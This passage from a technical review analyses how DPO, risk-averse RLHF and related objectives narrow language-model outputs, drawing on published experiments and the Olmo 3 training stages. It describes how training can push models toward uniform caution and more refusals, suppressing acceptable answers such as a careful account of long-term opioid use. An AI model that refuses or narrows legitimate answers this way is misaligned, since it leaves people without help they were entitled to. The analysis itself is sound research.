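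Razin and colleagues produced displacement by training models with DPO on a single prompt. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and each answer was one token long. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained were other spellings of "yes", which is harmless.

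One DPO step on such a pair would always raise the preferred token if all scores could move independently, but in a network they can't. The network represents the text so far as a vector and scores each token by comparing that vector with the token's own. Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the text's vector along the difference between the two token vectors. Every other token's score then rises or falls depending on how well its vector lines up with that difference. "No" and "Never" have much in common, so most of their shared meaning cancels, and what remains can point towards "Yes".

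In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to train two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt. The researchers always ranked a refusal above a non-refusal, and used a reward model to rank two responses of the same type. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, so most of the training taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

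This is the opposite of excessive caution, but it is relevant to narrowing because the training penalised acceptable outputs. Making a rejected refusal less likely also made similar refusals less likely. Training on pairs of good medical answers that differ only slightly in tone could plausibly have the same effect on other good answers.

To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the network's internal vectors. They add up the vectors along each answer, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. In separate tests on general preference data, training on pairs with higher scores made the preferred answers' probability fall further, while training on pairs with low scores raised it. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not usefully predict these changes.

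Training on only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall in refusals. Adding ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers also prevented the fall but raised refusal rates less. Clear contrasts between good and bad answers therefore seem to matter more than the number of comparisons.

### Weakening the penalty on rare answers

If squeezing comes from penalising answers that are already rare, a developer could simply reduce the penalty as they become rare. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, multiply the rejected answer's term in the DPO loss by a gate,

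g = σ(50(s − 0.1)),

where s is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the answer's tokens. At an s of 0.2, the gate is 0.99 and training proceeds almost as usual. It falls to 0.5 at an s of 0.1 and to about 0.007 as s approaches zero. A second version of the gate looks at the answer's least likely tokens instead of the mean. Because the gated gap grows more slowly, the loss also keeps raising the preferred answer for longer.

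In Pythia-410M trained on Anthropic-HH, standard DPO lowered the average log-probability of preferred answers by 11.9 and that of unrelated responses by 27.6. With the gate, the average rose by 1.2 for preferred answers and fell by only 1.4 for unrelated responses. Ren and Sutherland's remedy did poorly, lowering the average for preferred answers by 12.2. Two alternative losses did much better than standard DPO even without a gate. IPO, which trains the model toward a fixed gap instead of an ever larger one, lowered the average for preferred answers by about 1, and Cal-DPO, which ties the rewards to fixed targets, raised it by about 1.

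The gate raised the preferred answers in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. But standard DPO didn't always harm them. On Anthropic-HH, they fell by 6.2 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, a model of about the same size. On UltraFeedback, they rose in LLaMA-7B even without the gate. The risk of squeezing under DPO evidently depends on the model and the data.

The gate also leaves the rejected answers more likely than standard DPO does. Their log-probability fell by 7.3 with the gate and by 26.4 under standard DPO, so their probability fell by a factor of about 1,500 instead of nearly 300 billion. The smaller reduction may be enough for an answer that was already rare, but Mouiche and Bahi leave the balance between safety and helpfulness to future work. In their test of the finished answers, which used only 30 prompts, GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 preferred the gated models'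 answers in 52% to 69% of comparisons.

### Penalties that preserved variety

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, found that a model trained only with penalties can keep its answers varied. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and an automatic check marked them right or wrong. One version of the training only made right answers more likely, while another only made wrong answers less likely. They compared both versions with GRPO and PPO, two standard algorithms that learn from right and wrong answers together.

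The table gives pass@1 and pass@256 in percent. MATH is a standard test set, and AIME 2025 is a harder competition.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
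| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, right answers weighted at 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Penalties alone raised the MATH score for a single attempt by 12.5 points without lowering the score at 256 attempts. Rewarding right answers without penalizing wrong ones lowered the score at 256 attempts by 5.7 points. The AIME differences at 256 attempts are less reliable, because the competition has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. Entropy showed the same pattern as the MATH scores. It stayed close to the starting model's level under penalties alone, fell quickly under rewards alone, and ended up in between under GRPO and PPO.

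Zhu and colleagues explain this with almost the same calculation as Ren and Sutherland. A penalty on a wrong token raises the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. They regard this as an advantage because it moves probability to alternatives that were already plausible under the model. Their formula also multiplies the penalty's effect by the probability of the penalised token, so for a token with a 1% chance, the effect is a hundredth of what it would otherwise be. On-policy sampling has much the same effect on average, because the model rarely samples an unlikely token, so training rarely penalises it.

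They also stress that the penalties stop once a model no longer gives wrong answers to a problem. This probably explains more than the formula does, because the probabilities of right and wrong answers sum to one, so raising the total for right answers is mathematically the same goal as lowering the total for wrong ones. The two kinds of training can differ only because they estimate that goal from a few samples and because details of their implementation differ. Rewarding right answers makes the ones the model happened to draw more likely and equally good ones that it didn't draw less likely, and this continues after the model has mastered the problem.

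Penalties alone also worked well on a second model, Qwen3-4B. It can reason at length before answering, but Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode turned off. Penalising wrong answers brought its MATH score to 94.0% with one attempt and 98.0% with 64, almost exactly what it achieves with the mode on. Rewarding only right answers didn't improve the model.

The results have limits. Both models come from the Qwen family, which is unusually strong at mathematics, and all the training runs included a small entropy bonus. Training on penalties alone made performance worse after hundreds of steps, though the version that gave right answers a weight of 0.1 avoided this. Pass@k also doesn't measure variety among the right answers.

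### Which case safety training resembles

None of these experiments penalised harmful answers and then measured how varied the harmless ones were, so any conclusion about safety training is an inference from the theory. That conclusion depends mainly on where the penalised answers come from.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on cautious examples, then runs DPO on stored pairs in which the rejected answers are harmful ones written by people or other models. The model would almost never write those answers itself, so this fits the squeezing case, and probability should shift to whatever answer the model already gives most often. If it usually tells patients to ask their doctor about opioids, that reply becomes more common, and the careful account of long-term use becomes rarer along with the answer giving a dangerous dose. If it usually gives the careful account, the same penalty makes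 that more common instead. A model that has already learned to be cautious will therefore tend to become more uniformly cautious, although squeezing doesn't favour caution in itself.

A model that often gives harmful answers is closer to the case Zhu and colleagues studied. It could be early in its safety training or responding to prompts designed to provoke harm. Penalising those answers should move probability to the alternatives, and the penalties should fade as the harmful answers disappear.

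That comparison holds only if the penalties fall on harmful answers. A mathematics checker penalizes only wrong answers. But as Zhu and colleagues note, RLHF often subtracts a batch's average score from each reward, so an acceptable answer can count as negative because the others scored higher. Using a model's own outputs is also not enough to make a penalty safe. The models in Razin and colleagues' safety experiment learned from their own responses, and training still damaged them because most of the rejected responses were refusals.

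A single unlikely token can also make a whole answer rare. A safety-trained model may almost never begin its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure", yet continue fluently if something makes it start that way. A penalty on a stored harmful answer would then squeeze the distribution mainly at the opening, where the most likely alternative is often the start of a refusal. If so, the narrowing would appear first as more refusals, and only later as less variety among the answers the model does give.

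The effect can spread to other prompts. In Ren and Sutherland's analysis, a training step on one prompt changes the answers to another more when the network's outputs for the two depend on its weights in similar ways. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* applies this analysis to over-refusal, focusing on the first token of the reply. A penalty on answers about opioid overdoses could therefore change the answers to ordinary questions about prescriptions, even if the training data contained no such questions.

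## Experiments that train against the worst outcomes

If the previous two sections are right, a penalty confined to harmful answers can leave good ones unchanged, but a scorer that makes fine distinctions, or a penalty on already rare text, can damage them. A few experiments test risk-averse optimisation more directly by training language models on a risk measure, which replaces the average reward with a number that depends more heavily on one end of the reward distribution. Most concern sentiment, toxicity or mathematics, and few test whether outputs become less varied.

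### Two risk measures

CVaR, the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes, can be written as

CVaR_α(R) = E[R | R ≤ q_α],

where q_α is the cut-off below which that fraction of rewards falls. If many outcomes tie at the cut-off, only enough of them count to make up the fraction.

The exponential or entropic objective has no cut-off. It is

J_λ = (1/λ) log E[exp(λR)].

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* that the risk-sensitive objective J approaches the average reward as λ approaches zero. A positive λ moves J towards the best reward (risk seeking), and a negative λ moves it towards the worst (risk aversion). Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time and earns 1 point for each correct answer. The average reward is 0.5, J is 0.72 at a λ of 2 and 0.28 at a λ of −2, and the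 average over the worst tenth of outcomes (the CVaR) is 0.

CVaR also has an equivalent form, which Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use for training in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*:

CVaR_α(R) = max over t of { t − E[max(t − R, 0)] / α }.

This form makes it possible to work out what a worst-case objective does to acceptable answers. For a given threshold t, every answer that scores above t counts the same, and every answer below t loses its shortfall divided by α. That is an ordinary average of a modified reward. With a KL penalty on the whole output distribution, the best possible model is therefore proportional to

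π_ref(y) exp(−max(t − R(y), 0) / (αβ)).

In the earlier chronic pain example, with β at 1 and training on the worst tenth of answers, if only the dangerous answer H loses a point, its shortfall counts as 10 points. H almost vanishes, while A, B and C (physiotherapy, non-opioid drugs and the account of long-term opioid use) keep their original ratios. The cautious scorer instead deducts 0.2 points from B, 0.5 from C and 1 from H, so the best threshold is −0.2, B's score. A and B keep their 4:3 ratio because neither falls below that threshold, but C's shortfall of 0.3 counts as 3 points.

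| Objective, with β = 1 | A | B | C | H | Effective number of acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 2.7 |
| Worst tenth | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.01 | under 0.001 | 2.1 |
| Average reward, H charged 10 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.16 | under 0.001 | 2.7 |

So a worst-case objective gives no weight to small differences among high-scoring answers and magnifies differences among low-scoring ones. It reduces variety when acceptable but contested answers score below the threshold along with harmful ones. As before, penalizing only H more heavily avoids this.

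### Blindness to success

CVaR can also exclude good answers altogether. If a model goes from answering a question correctly half the time to 80% of the time, the worst tenth of its answers are still all wrong, so CVaR does not change. It starts to rise only when accuracy passes 90%.

The gradient estimate in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem. It weights each answer in the tail by R − q_α, its reward minus the cut-off. If every answer in the tail is an equally bad failure, each reward equals the cut-off, so all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing. Greenberg and colleagues (2022), who studied this problem in reinforcement learning, call it blindness to success. To avoid it, they train on all outcomes at first and gradually narrow the focus to the worst ones.

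This problem doesn't arise when harm is rare. In the first section's example, one answer in a thousand recommended a lethal dose. If training uses only the worst 1% of answers, the cut-off is zero, so the lethal answers have a weight of −100 and the harmless answers in the tail have a weight of zero. CVaR therefore works well for failures that are rarer than the chosen fraction and poorly for common ones.

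The weights in this estimate are never positive, so it lowers the probability of bad answers without directly raising that of good ones. The mechanisms described in the previous section then determine where the freed probability goes. The model has just produced the answers itself, so this case is closer to Zhu and colleagues' penalties on wrong mathematics answers than to DPO on stored text.

### Risk-averse RLHF in small models

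Chaudhary and colleagues wanted to reduce rare, severe outputs, which a limit on average harm can miss because very good outputs offset very bad ones. They started with models already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text. In each round, the model continued a batch of prompts and a fixed reward model scored the results. The model learned from every continuation early in training, but the researchers then dropped more and more of the best-scoring ones until only the worst-scoring fraction remained. They kept the usual KL penalty.

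In the main task, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) had to continue film reviews as positively as possible. The table shows average sentiment for the most negative prompts, along with perplexity and distinct n-grams.

| Model | Tail sentiment | Perplexity | Distinct words | Distinct pairs | Distinct triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −2.61 | 44.0 | 0.902 | 0.969 | 0.946 |
| Fine-tuned on positive reviews | −2.47 | 39.6 | 0.916 | 0.963 | 0.937 |
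| Standard RLHF | −1.16 | 44.3 | 0.887 | 0.966 | 0.945 |
| Risk-averse RLHF | −0.44 | 47.4 | 0.874 | 0.966 | 0.947 |

Risk aversion raised tail sentiment from −1.16 to −0.44, though results varied considerably across three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51. The gains on two toxicity tasks were smaller but more consistent. In a single run with the larger GPT-J (6 billion parameters), tail sentiment rose from −1.51 to −1.11. Risk-averse RLHF also beat standard RLHF across the full range of film review prompts.

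The distinct n-gram scores barely changed, and Chaudhary and colleagues count the text among the most diverse produced by the methods they compared. But their score is the number of unique n-grams divided by the length of the text, so it mainly measures repetition within a text. A model that wrote the same well-phrased review every time could still get a perfect score on each one. To detect narrowing, the researchers would have had to sample many continuations of the same prompt and compare them.

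The rise in perplexity is slightly more informative. Chaudhary and colleagues computed it on a fixed set of positive texts from the test data, so it reflects how likely the model is to write acceptable text that people wrote. Perplexity rose from 44.3 with standard RLHF to 47.4 with risk-averse training. Because the difference compounds with every token, a typical 48-token passage became about 25 times less likely. Standard RLHF had already caused a larger increase, from 39.6 to 44.3. When the researchers made training more risk-averse by cutting the fraction of continuations used from 0.4 to 0.2, average sentiment rose from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. None of this shows that whole kinds of review disappeared, because a model can become less likely to write particular texts while still writing others like them.

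The reward did not account for whether a continuation was consistent with its prompt. In one example, the prompt called a film awful and its plot stupid, then ended at "The acting". The risk-averse model continued "was fantastic and I loved", which contradicts the start of the review but scored 0.69, compared with −1.50 for standard RLHF's continuation. An honest negative review is acceptable text in most settings, but it counts as a bad outcome in this task.

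The experiment also provides little evidence about a model's worst answers to any one prompt, because Chaudhary and colleagues chose the lowest-scoring continuations from a batch of different prompts. Most of those continuations probably came from prompts that began badly, so the method may work largely by giving hard prompts more training.

Liu and colleagues instead define the tail separately for each prompt. Their model receives a prompt and a risk level α, and during training it generates several answers to each such pair. A small network predicts the threshold t for that prompt and level. After training, a user can set α to make the same model more or less cautious. Most of their results come from Pythia-70M, which is even smaller than GPT-2. They trained it at risk levels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it at the levels in between.

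For comparison, Liu and colleagues used Chaudhary and colleagues' method to train separate models, each at a fixed level. The table gives scores for two of these models and the adjustable model. Higher scores are better, and the two tasks use different scales.

| Model | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
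| Trained on the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable level | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

On film reviews, the more cautious of the two fixed models did better on the worst outcomes and somewhat worse on the broader average, although the standard deviations were about 0.25. On harmlessness, it did better on both. This isn't surprising, because the harmlessness score doesn't measure usefulness, so a model that replied to every request with the same bland sentence could score very well.

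Liu and colleagues warn that overly conservative behaviour can needlessly reduce helpfulness or diversity, and they recommend a larger α for casual conversation and creative writing. Their main results are tail scores and safety ratings from another language model, which do not show whether the larger α preserves diversity. With an adjustable model, researchers could test this by sampling repeated answers to the same prompts at several levels of α and counting the acceptable ones, without comparing models trained differently.

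### Opposite results in mathematics

Two projects trained models on mathematics with risk measures and reached seemingly contradictory conclusions. *RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that risk aversion kept entropy up and that risk seeking made it collapse. Jiang and colleagues report that risk seeking improved pass@k, which usually falls when a model's answers narrow.

Ren and colleagues' RiskPO method samples ten answers to each of five questions. It groups these into ten bundles, each with one answer to every question, and scores each bundle from 0 to 5. An additional correct answer has a weight of 1.5 in the lowest-scoring fifth of bundles, 1 in the middle three fifths and 0 in the top fifth. A risk-seeking version gives the extra weight to the top fifth and ignores the lowest.

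Both versions started at about 52% accuracy on the MATH test. The risk-seeking version led for the first 50 steps but stalled at 54%, and its entropy fell sharply. The risk-averse version reached 56%, and its entropy fell at first, then levelled off at about 0.2. In separate tests on six harder benchmarks, RiskPO solved an average of 46.7% of problems with one attempt, compared with 40.4% for GRPO. On some of these benchmarks, its lead grew as the number of attempts rose to 16.

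Jiang and colleagues put the entropic objective into GRPO and applied it separately to each question's answers. The table shows their average scores on six benchmarks with λ = 2. Each cell gives pass@1 and pass@32 in percent.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Risk-seeking GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
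| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

With more than 256 attempts, several GRPO-trained models did worse than they had before training. Risk-seeking training prevented this in some of them, but not in Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Entropy was lowest under standard GRPO, although it didn't rise steadily with λ.

A simulation with 100 possible actions suggests why risk seeking might help. The model started with a strong preference for an action with a reward of 0.6, while another action had a reward of 1. Training found the better action when λ was at least 4 and otherwise stayed at 0.6. A large λ amplifies the reward from a rare success enough to overcome the model's initial preference.

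### Does risk aversion protect entropy?

Ren and colleagues explain their result with a formula for how one training step changes the entropy of the answers to a prompt. In a simplified model where each answer has its own adjustable score,

change in entropy ≈ −η Cov(log π(y), A(y)),

where η is the step size and A(y) is the advantage of answer y. Entropy falls if training favours answers that were already likely, and rises if it favours unlikely ones.

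They then prove that a risk-averse objective makes this covariance no larger than ordinary training does. The proof assumes that log-probability is high at both ends of the reward scale, where the model does very well or very badly. To check this assumption, they sampled 16 answers to each training question from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared questions by average reward, and found the same pattern.

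However, the check compares different questions, while the formula describes the answers to a single question. When a question has only right and wrong answers, the assumption can hold only if the right answers and the wrong answers have the same average log-probability. The covariance is then zero under either objective, so the theorem predicts no difference between the two objectives.

The formula also describes total entropy, not the entropy of the acceptable answers. In the simplified model, all correct answers to a question have the same advantage, so a training step raises their scores equally and changes neither their ratios nor their entropy. In real networks that entropy can change, but neither project measured it. Jiang and colleagues found that risk-seeking training produced more unique final answers, but a competition problem usually has only one correct answer, so most of the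 extra ones must have been wrong.

One way to reconcile the results is to ask which questions each objective favours. Let p be the share of answers to a question that are correct. Under the entropic objective, the benefit of a small increase in p is

w = (e^λ − 1) / (λ[1 + p(e^λ − 1)]).

| Objective | 10% correct | 50% correct | 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk seeking, λ = 2 | 1.95 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
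| Average reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk averse, λ = −2 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 1.95 |

Risk seeking gives a hard question about four times the weight of an easy one, and risk aversion does the reverse. For a single question, the entropy formula becomes

−η · w · p(1 − p) · (average log-probability of right answers − average log-probability of wrong answers).

Ren and colleagues' check suggests that a model is confidently wrong on hard questions and confidently right on easy ones. If so, training on hard questions raises entropy and training on easy ones lowers it. Risk seeking over the answers to each question should then preserve entropy, which agrees with what Jiang and colleagues observed.

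RiskPO measures risk across questions instead. The worst outcomes in a mixed set of questions tend to come from the hard ones, so risk aversion across questions might favour hard questions, just as risk seeking within a question does. The two results would then be consistent, even though one method is called risk-averse and the other risk-seeking.

The arithmetic doesn't support this for RiskPO. The value of one more correct answer depends on how the model did on the other four questions in the bundle. RiskPO picks those at random, so a hard question is no more likely than an easy one to be grouped with questions the model gets wrong. The score of a random bundle is the sum of five independent results, each correct with the same overall probability, so its distribution is binomial and depends only on the model's average accuracy. A model with higher average accuracy therefore does better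 under any risk measure that rewards higher scores, whether risk-averse or risk-seeking. In principle, RiskPO's two versions and ordinary training all have the same goal.

The differences between the runs must then come from how training estimates and optimizes that goal, or from chance. One possible cause is the sign of the weights. RiskPO gives the best bundles a weight of zero and all others a negative weight, and in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, training on penalties alone preserved entropy. That could help explain RiskPO's advantage over GRPO, but it can't easily explain the contrast with risk seeking, because Ren and colleagues' general formula gives the risk-seeking version negative weights too.

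Bundling itself seems to help. On two easier benchmarks, RiskPO averaged 68.3% with bundles of five and 65.8% without bundling, slightly below GRPO's 66.6%. Ren and colleagues also found that RiskPO did better than GRPO on the lower tail of the training rewards, though the average rewards were almost the same. Something in RiskPO evidently helped with difficult questions, but the two methods differ in several ways besides how they treat risk. For example, GRPO gets no training signal from a question if all the sampled answers are wrong.

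Neither project ran the experiment most relevant to caution. Jiang and colleagues trained only with λ at zero or above, so none of their models was risk-averse. The formula does suggest how risk aversion might affect safety training in which a harmless answer earns 1 point and a harmful one earns 0. At a λ of −2, a prompt that produces harm 1% of the time has a weight of 3.0, while a prompt that produces harm 90% of the time has a weight of 0.47. Risk aversion within each prompt would therefore concentrate training on prompts that the model already handles safely almost every time, which is a milder form of blindness to success.

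### Caution about the reward itself

Developers can also be cautious about whether a score is right, since training favors answers that the reward model mistakenly scores too high. One early remedy was to train several reward models and give each answer the lowest of their scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proposed predicting a range of scores for each answer, reflecting how differently people might judge it, and training on a lower quantile, a value near the bottom of that range.

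Both methods treat disagreement as a risk, so they can penalize acceptable answers. Suppose three reward models all give A, the physiotherapy answer, 0.6 points, but give C, the account of long-term opioid use, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. C has the higher average, 0.7, but the lower minimum, 0.4. In the reference model, C is half as likely as A. With β at 0.1, training on the average makes C 1.4 times as likely as A, while training on the minimum makes it about one fifteenth as likely. The lowest score alone doesn't show whether C poses a real danger that the other two reward models missed, in which case the correction is useful, or whether doctors legitimately disagree about it, in which case training has made a good answer much less likely.

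Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, apply risk measures to preferences without a reward model. They build on a method that treats training as a game, in which a model's answer competes with another answer and a preference model estimates how likely it is to win. Ordinarily, the model maximises its average chance of winning. Horwitz and colleagues replace this average with a risk measure over the opposing answers, and their framework can also apply one over different groups of raters. The model can play against itself, and the game settles at

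π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(W(y)/β),

where W(y) is the risk-adjusted chance that answer y beats an answer drawn from π* itself.

This has the same form as the optimum under a KL penalty, with W in place of the reward. Its effect on variety therefore depends on the gaps in W between acceptable answers. Horwitz and colleagues object that an average cannot distinguish an answer that some people love and others hate from one that everybody finds acceptable. A risk-averse measure over groups of raters scores the second higher. But Horwitz and colleagues also want training to respect the variety of legitimate answers that different users need, and some of those answers will be divisive.

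In their experiments, risk-adjusted models won more comparisons on safety, with no statistically significant loss in overall preference. They describe this as robustness without loss of performance. But win rates are based on comparisons of individual answers, so a model that always recommended the same widely accepted treatment could win as often as one that recommended six different treatments across its answers.

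## Experiments that trace the loss through the stages of training

Ordinary post-training has no explicit risk measure, though developers mix cautious examples into the data. Researchers have measured the diversity of models' outputs before and after each training stage to find out where it falls, but an early attempt identified the wrong stage.

### A wrong diagnosis

Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) compared OpenAI's base model davinci with its assistant text-davinci-002. Replies from davinci to the question "are bugs real?" varied widely, but the assistant almost always replied that there is no one answer. It often gave a single next token a probability above 99%. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text turned into nonsense before the answers became usefully different. When the author rewrote part of a reply and let the assistant continue, it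 usually returned to the same ending.

The model's answers were narrow even where caution hardly matters, so caution alone doesn't seem to explain the narrowing. When the model had to name a random number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci spread its choices fairly evenly. This preference is hard to explain by the author's first guess, which was that the model had learned a stock reply to controversial questions, meant to avoid alienating anyone, and was now giving it to a silly one.

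The original title of *Mysteries of mode collapse* attributed the collapse to RLHF, but OpenAI had trained the model it studied, text-davinci-002, by supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model outputs that raters had given top marks. RLHF may still have contributed indirectly. A comment under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* quotes Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, as saying that the model outputs came from "a mix of previously trained models". If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, fine-tuning could have passed their tendencies on to text-davinci-002.

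A follow-up post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, added text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF and which didn't concentrate its answers on 97. Across several random-number prompts, the entropy of the base model, davinci, was not consistently higher than that of the two assistants. The follow-up also retested a story that text-davinci-002 had kept ending with the narrator walking out. At a low temperature, davinci ended it that way in six of ten attempts.

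A reader objected that next-token entropy is the wrong measure. OpenAI had once overtrained a model to write positive text, and all its stories ended in a wedding party. Such a model could have many plausible next words at every step and still always reach the same ending. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* supports this distinction between token-level diversity and the diversity of whole outputs. In a controlled series of models, supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affected the two differently.

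### Fine-tuning with and without RLHF

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained two base models themselves, using supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and RLHF. They tested the models on summarisation and on following instructions, using GPT-4 in place of human judges. RLHF made the models better at handling inputs unlike their training data, but their outputs were less varied than after fine-tuning alone.

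Kirk and Mediratta distinguish variety among the answers to one prompt from variety across prompts. A model that ends every reply with advice to consult a professional, whether the question is about back pain, taxes or a leaking roof, lacks variety across prompts even if its answers to each question differ. In their experiment, RLHF reduced both kinds of variety in summarisation. But Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, point out that the experiment found no meaningful difference in variety for instruction following, which is closer to what people use assistants for.

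RLHF started from the fine-tuned model, so this comparison shows only the further effect of RLHF, not how much variety fine-tuning had already removed.

### Three routes through Olmo 3

To measure the whole loss, researchers need the base model and every version that followed it. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released all of these along with the training data. Karouzos and colleagues used 13 of the 7-billion-parameter versions, which follow three routes from the same base model:

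- The three Think models learn to reason step by step before answering. Their fine-tuning data consist of about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning follow.
- The three Instruct models answer directly. They go through the same three stages, but their fine-tuning data come from a wider range of sources.
- The six RL-Zero models skip fine-tuning and DPO. They go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a mixture.

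Karouzos and colleagues tested all 13 on 15 tasks, with 16 answers per prompt. The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's score.

| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

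Embedding distance has known flaws, but these losses are large, and the Vendi Score also fell, from about 3.4 effective answers to 1.8. The choice of temperature doesn't explain the loss either, because all models ran at 0.6 and the base model would have been more varied at its recommended setting of 1.0.

Instruct's 38% loss is measured against the base model, but its fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had already lost 62% of the base model's variety. The second round of fine-tuning therefore raised variety from 38% of the base level to 62%, using the same method that had reduced it in the first round but a different dataset.

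Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of teachers. Two teachers with similar training write similar answers, and a model that imitates them learns to do the same. This is plausible, but the datasets also differ in other ways, such as whether they include reasoning, and no run changed only the number of teachers.

How much variety a stage removes also depends on how much earlier stages left. DPO reduced variety by 23 points in Instruct but by only 4 in Think, which had little left. Its largest reductions in Instruct were on tasks where variety had survived fine-tuning, including 63 points on predicting a program's output and 53 on summarising news articles. The squeezing effect may have contributed, but these measurements can't separate it from the effect of the preferences in the data. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO raised Instruct's variety by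 21 points and reinforcement learning then reduced it by 37. A ranking of the three methods by how much variety they remove would therefore not carry over to another model.

The RL-Zero models kept most of their variety partly because they changed so little. They solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A judge model rated their stories better than the base model's only about half the time. But one of them, which had extra training on code, raised its first-attempt score on the HumanEval programming test from 2% to 67%, and its stories lost almost no variety. Evidently, a model can improve greatly at one skill without its unrelated answers narrowing. Still, reinforcement learning that starts from the base model doesn't always preserve variety. The version with mixed rewards lost about half its variety on Alpaca,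 a set of everyday instructions.

### Which tasks lost the most

If caution were the main cause, responses to prompts about contested or sensitive subjects should lose more variety than responses to harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of the base model's variety that remained at the end of each training route.

| Task | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero average |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, very short news summaries | 20 | 18 | 94 |
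| TruthfulQA, questions that invite misconceptions | 21 | 33 | 99 |
| PRISM, contested topics and values | 22 | 22 | 95 |
| HumanEval, short programs | 28 | 23 | 105 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 30 | 45 | 95 |
| WritingPrompts, stories | 37 | 37 | 100 |
| WildBench, difficult requests from real users | 52 | 35 | 89 |
| MATH-Geometry, competition problems | 62 | 51 | 92 |

Responses on contested topics lost a lot of variety, but news summaries lost slightly more and short programs almost as much. Caution can't easily explain why a model writes the same summary of a news story 16 times. A broader cause, such as imitating a small number of teachers, fits this pattern better. Caution may still have added to the loss on PRISM, but the total loss doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

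The measurements on PRISM also don't show which views disappeared. Karouzos and colleagues used another network to judge whether pairs of answers contradicted each other. By that measure, Think's answers still contradicted each other slightly more than they agreed, while the reverse was true of Instruct's. The contradictions could reflect different opinions or inconsistency.

TruthfulQA is the task closest to training against false answers. Think's answers to it lost 79% of their variety without becoming more accurate. Its first answer was correct 8.6% of the time, compared with 10.0% for the base model, and the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 fell from 28.5% to 19.3%. The scoring seems strict, since no model got more than about 12% right on the first attempt. Taking each model's most common answer made the scores slightly worse, which suggests that this answer was often the misconception.

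### Does step-by-step reasoning cause the loss?

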